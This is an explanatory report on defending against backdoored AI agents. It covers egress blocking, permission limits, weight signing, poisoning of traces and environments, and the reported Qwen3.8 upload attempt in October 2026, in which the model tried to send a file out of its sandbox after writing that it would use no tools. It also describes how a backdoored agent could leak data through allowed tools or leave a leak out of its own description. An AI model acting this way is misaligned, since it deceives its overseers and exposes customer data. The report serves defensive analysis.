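Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, recommends blocking all outgoing traffic by default and allowing only the destinations that the task requires, such as the site that supplies software packages. Companies should also block the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys, and log blocked calls, since these may be the only sign that something is wrong. These rules would have stopped the retail agent's leak to an unknown server and the pretraining backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which has to download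 a script from the attacker.

Few public tests of these measures exist, and the measures are easy to get wrong. Bartlett (2026), in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, tested ways to stop a local agent from contacting outside servers, and two looked fine but had no effect. A company can check its own block by having the agent send a harmless message to an unapproved server the company owns and seeing whether it arrives. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, adds that the company should confirm the agent can still do its job afterwards.

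### Harm through allowed tools

A retail agent has to be able to issue refunds, so a network block won't stop a backdoor that sends refunds to the wrong account. An agent that can email customers can also email their data to someone else. If the shop approves an entire cloud storage service because it keeps its own files there, a backdoored agent could send data to an attacker's account on the same service. Approving only the shop's own account would be safer.

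Narrower permissions reduce this remaining harm. If the software lets the agent open only the record of the customer it is talking to, each triggered conversation exposes one customer at most. Similarly, if a shop limits refunds without approval to $50 each and 100 a day, it can lose at most $5,000 a day through them.

Human approval can cover larger refunds and other serious actions, but not every tool call. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day with ten tool calls each, and a person needs 15 seconds to check a call. Checking all 20,000 calls would take 83 hours a day, and reviewers would probably soon stop reading carefully. Checking only the 200 riskiest would take 50 minutes.

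The person approving an action should see the actual recipient and data, not the agent's description of them. A backdoored agent might omit a leak from its description, and even an ordinary model's account of its plans can be wrong.

### What a signature proves

To sign a checkpoint, the publisher runs the file *W* through a hash function *H*, which produces a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature *s*:

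$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(W)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(W), s) = \text{true}.$$

Changing even one weight changes the file's fingerprint, so the signature check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the publisher's private key signed exactly this file. Checking it protects a developer against tampered copies passed off as the original, and against models published under lookalike names if the developer already has the real publisher's key.

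Signing a model's weights catches edits made between signing and use, provided that the software checks the signature each time it loads the model. It doesn't show that the training was clean. A company that unknowingly pretrained on poisoned web text would sign the backdoored model in good faith, and an attacker can sign their own poisoned model under their own name. Signing also doesn't help against an employee who edits the weights before the company signs them.

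A publisher can also sign a list of the datasets and base model it used. If someone later finds poison in one of those datasets, developers can check the lists to see which models are affected. But the signature doesn't prove that a list is accurate. Confirming that would mean repeating the training, which is expensive even for a small model.

A checkpoint from anyone other than the original publisher needs to name its base model, so that others can compare the two files and look for the kind of edit that Zeng and colleagues made. They want repositories to show a model's origin and audit status before anyone can download it, and to warn users that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety. They also warn that a model's popularity isn't evidence of safety, and they advise companies to prefer official releases and to ask vendors for the base model, the changes made to it and the evidence from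 any audit.

Governments have also used the developer's country as a cruder test of provenance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies in October 2026 to remove the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products from their systems. Such an order may reduce the risk from one developer, but it doesn't protect an agency whose approved supplier trains on poisoned traces.

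### Safer trace collection

A developer can record who supplied each trace, which teacher and software produced it, and which sites and tools the teacher used. These records make it much easier to clean up after poisoning, though they don't prevent it. If forty contractors each supply 100 of a developer's 4,000 traces and a reviewer finds a poisoned one, the developer can drop that contractor's 100 traces and retrain on the other 3,900. Without the records, the developer would have to suspect all 4,000.

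The record also lets the shop limit how many traces each contractor supplies. In Boisvert and colleagues' retail experiments, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, so a limit of 40 per contractor might stop one dishonest contractor from supplying enough to plant a backdoor. The limit should be a fixed number, not a percentage, because the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. This is only a rough safeguard, since the number needed varies with the training settings and one attacker could work under several names.

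To guard against environment poisoning, the developer can restrict the teacher to an approved list of sites. Private copies of sites, like those in WebArena, are safest. On live sites, the collector should also block advertisements and outside scripts. Restricting the sites makes the training data less varied, and a student that has practised on only a few sites may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

Another safeguard is to separate page content from instructions. The simplest way is to label page text as untrusted data and train the teacher not to follow instructions in it. This makes the teacher less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it still might, because it reads both kinds of text. A stricter design uses two models. One reads the page and extracts facts but has no tools, and the other uses the tools but never sees the page. This suits a task such as looking up a price, but it's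 awkward for a browsing agent that has to see the page to decide where to click.

Labelling does little to protect a deployed agent that already has a backdoor, because the backdoor's trigger doesn't have to be an instruction. The two-model design could help if the trigger is on a web page, since it would reach only the model without tools, but not if the trigger is in the user's request.

The developer can also discard traces in which the agent did something that the task didn't require. In the retail experiments, a simple search for outside addresses might be enough to find these traces. The developer could instead have the teacher collect traces without the tool that posts data, though the student would then need separate examples to learn to use that tool.

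Filtering is harder when the tool has legitimate uses, because the filter has to compare each action with the customer's request. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test such a filter. τ-Bench specifies the expected actions for each task, so a first test would be fairly easy to run.

### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's newest models, did something that looked a lot like a backdoor. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on October 26 by the Canadian AI company Cohere, reports that the model tried to send a file from a closed test environment to a storage server in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than three million times, according to Cornelißen.

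The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. The agent had to write a rule to detect malware that arrives through curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a test string. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

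Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Constantin reports that Cohere estimates a service running ten million agent steps a week could have up to 100 such calls at that rate.

#### Innocent explanations

The upload may have been behaviour left over from training. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains that companies train agents in thousands of simulated environments. If those environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, a model could learn to save files there by default. Cohere considers this explanation possible and says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

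The model tried an upload, but its detection rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, notes that this is a problem for some security engineers' suggestion that the model was just testing the rule.

Franzen reports two other details that make theft less likely. The test string contained none of the information the model had just gathered. And when VentureBeat, which published the article, sent a request to the storage address, the service replied that the address didn't exist. It may have existed during Cohere's test, but an attacker who wanted to collect data over several months would presumably have kept it open.

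Cohere also had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells competing models, including to governments. Its post called on governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models they run on their own computers. Alibaba hadn't responded when these reports appeared.

#### Replaying the command

To investigate, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. In 23–36% of them, Constantin writes, the model tried to contact the internal address that supplies cloud access keys. Adding an option that saves a download to disk raised the share of completions with a web address from 4% to 92%. That increase isn't very surprising, since a command with that option normally needs a web address.

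The trouble with this method is that it starts too late. The chance of an upload to a particular server is

$$P(\text{upload to server}) = P(\text{starts an upload}) \times P(\text{names server} \mid \text{starts an upload}),$$

and an experiment that supplies the start of the command tells us nothing about the first factor.

The security company Check Point ran a similar experiment and described it in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It replayed the recorded command 64 times, starting after the test string and just before the destination. According to Wes, the completions named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. Since each host appeared at least once, no single host can have appeared in more than 13 of the 64 replays, or about 20%.

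This is fairly good evidence against a backdoor that sends data to one fixed server, since a model with that backdoor should have named the server much more often. Any trigger in the original context would presumably still have been present in the replays. Cornelißen reports that Cohere's own script had also produced a mixture of destinations, including Amazon hosts, Microsoft hosts and placeholders.

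Check Point also replayed the session from an earlier point, where the model was checking which transfer programs were available. Swapping the order of two programs in that check changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. This is consistent with the model continuing a pattern in the preceding text, though a real backdoor could also be sensitive to small details.

Check Point also has an interest in this debate because it sells security for AI agents, but a security company would probably get more attention by confirming a backdoor than by casting doubt on one. Wes similarly concludes that the evidence points to an unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor. Wes adds that Check Point's replays, too, began after the model had started a tool call.

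#### The missing experiment

The first factor can be measured by running the original task from the beginning many times, with the network blocked. If a share *r* of runs leads to an upload, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

It would take about 30 runs to have a good chance of seeing a backdoor that works 10% of the time, and about 300 for one that works 1% of the time. Cohere's single clean re-run is therefore very weak evidence that there is no backdoor, but 300 clean runs would make it unlikely that anything in this task reliably triggers an upload. If the true rate is one in 100,000, it would take about 300,000 runs to have a good chance of seeing the behaviour again, and many more to find its cause.

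Researchers would also need to run the task on other models. Franzen notes that Cohere published no comparable results for Llama, DeepSeek or its own models. If an American model occasionally tried to upload test strings to Amazon's cloud, the Beijing address would look much less suspicious.

### Telling a backdoor from an error or an injection

These tests would help with any suspicious action by an agent:

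| Test | Backdoor | Ordinary error | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole task | The action recurs while the trigger is present | The action is usually rare | The action recurs while the planted text is present |
| Remove parts of the input | The action stops when the trigger goes, even if the trigger is harmless text | No single part need matter | The action stops when an instruction goes |
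| Check the destination | Usually a working server that the attacker controls | Often varied or invalid | The server named in the instruction |
| Try unrelated models | They ignore the trigger | They may make similar mistakes | Some of them also obey |
| Examine the training data or weights | Poisoned examples or a suspicious edit | At most, innocent examples of a similar habit | Nothing unusual |

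No single row of the table is conclusive. Hu and colleagues' weaker pretraining backdoors worked on fewer than 2% of single attempts, so a low success rate doesn't rule out a backdoor. Environment poisoning can produce results from both the backdoor and the injection columns, so investigators should also test the model from before fine-tuning and, ideally, a copy trained on clean traces.

An ordinary error is the best explanation so far for the Qwen incident. The action was very rare, the destinations varied, and nobody has identified a trigger. Neither Cohere nor the critics Franzen quotes pointed to a planted instruction. Bot Mutiny, citing a TechCrunch report, says an initial sceptic read Cohere's published traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba planted a backdoor. Only Alibaba can check whether its training data contain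 innocent examples of such uploads.

A company using the model doesn't have to wait for the answer, because an accidental upload of real customer data would also be harmful and the same network block stops both. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from this model until someone has investigated further. Cornelißen sees no acute problem for a company that runs it only as a chatbot without tools, because the model then can't upload anything.

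### Confirmed cases

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of a deployed agent with a backdoor from direct trace poisoning, environment poisoning or a backdoored base model. The working examples come from researchers, and Microsoft said in November that it hadn't seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique.

This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared yet leaves nothing in the logs, current detectors would miss many backdoors, and a company that found one might not publish it. But the attacks take effort, and an attacker can often get the same data through ordinary prompt injection or a stolen password.

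The word "backdoor" also appears in disputes about ordinary software. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* covers a warning from a Chinese government-run platform that some versions of Claude Code, released between April and June 2026, could send users' location and identity information to remote servers without consent. Anthropic rejects the label and says the code was meant to identify prohibited access, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy Claude's capabilities. No public independent audit has shown that it allowed remote control or the theft of source code. The disputed behaviour was in the program, not in a model's weights, so analysts could examine the code directly and the Chinese platform could tell users to fix the problem by installing a newer version.
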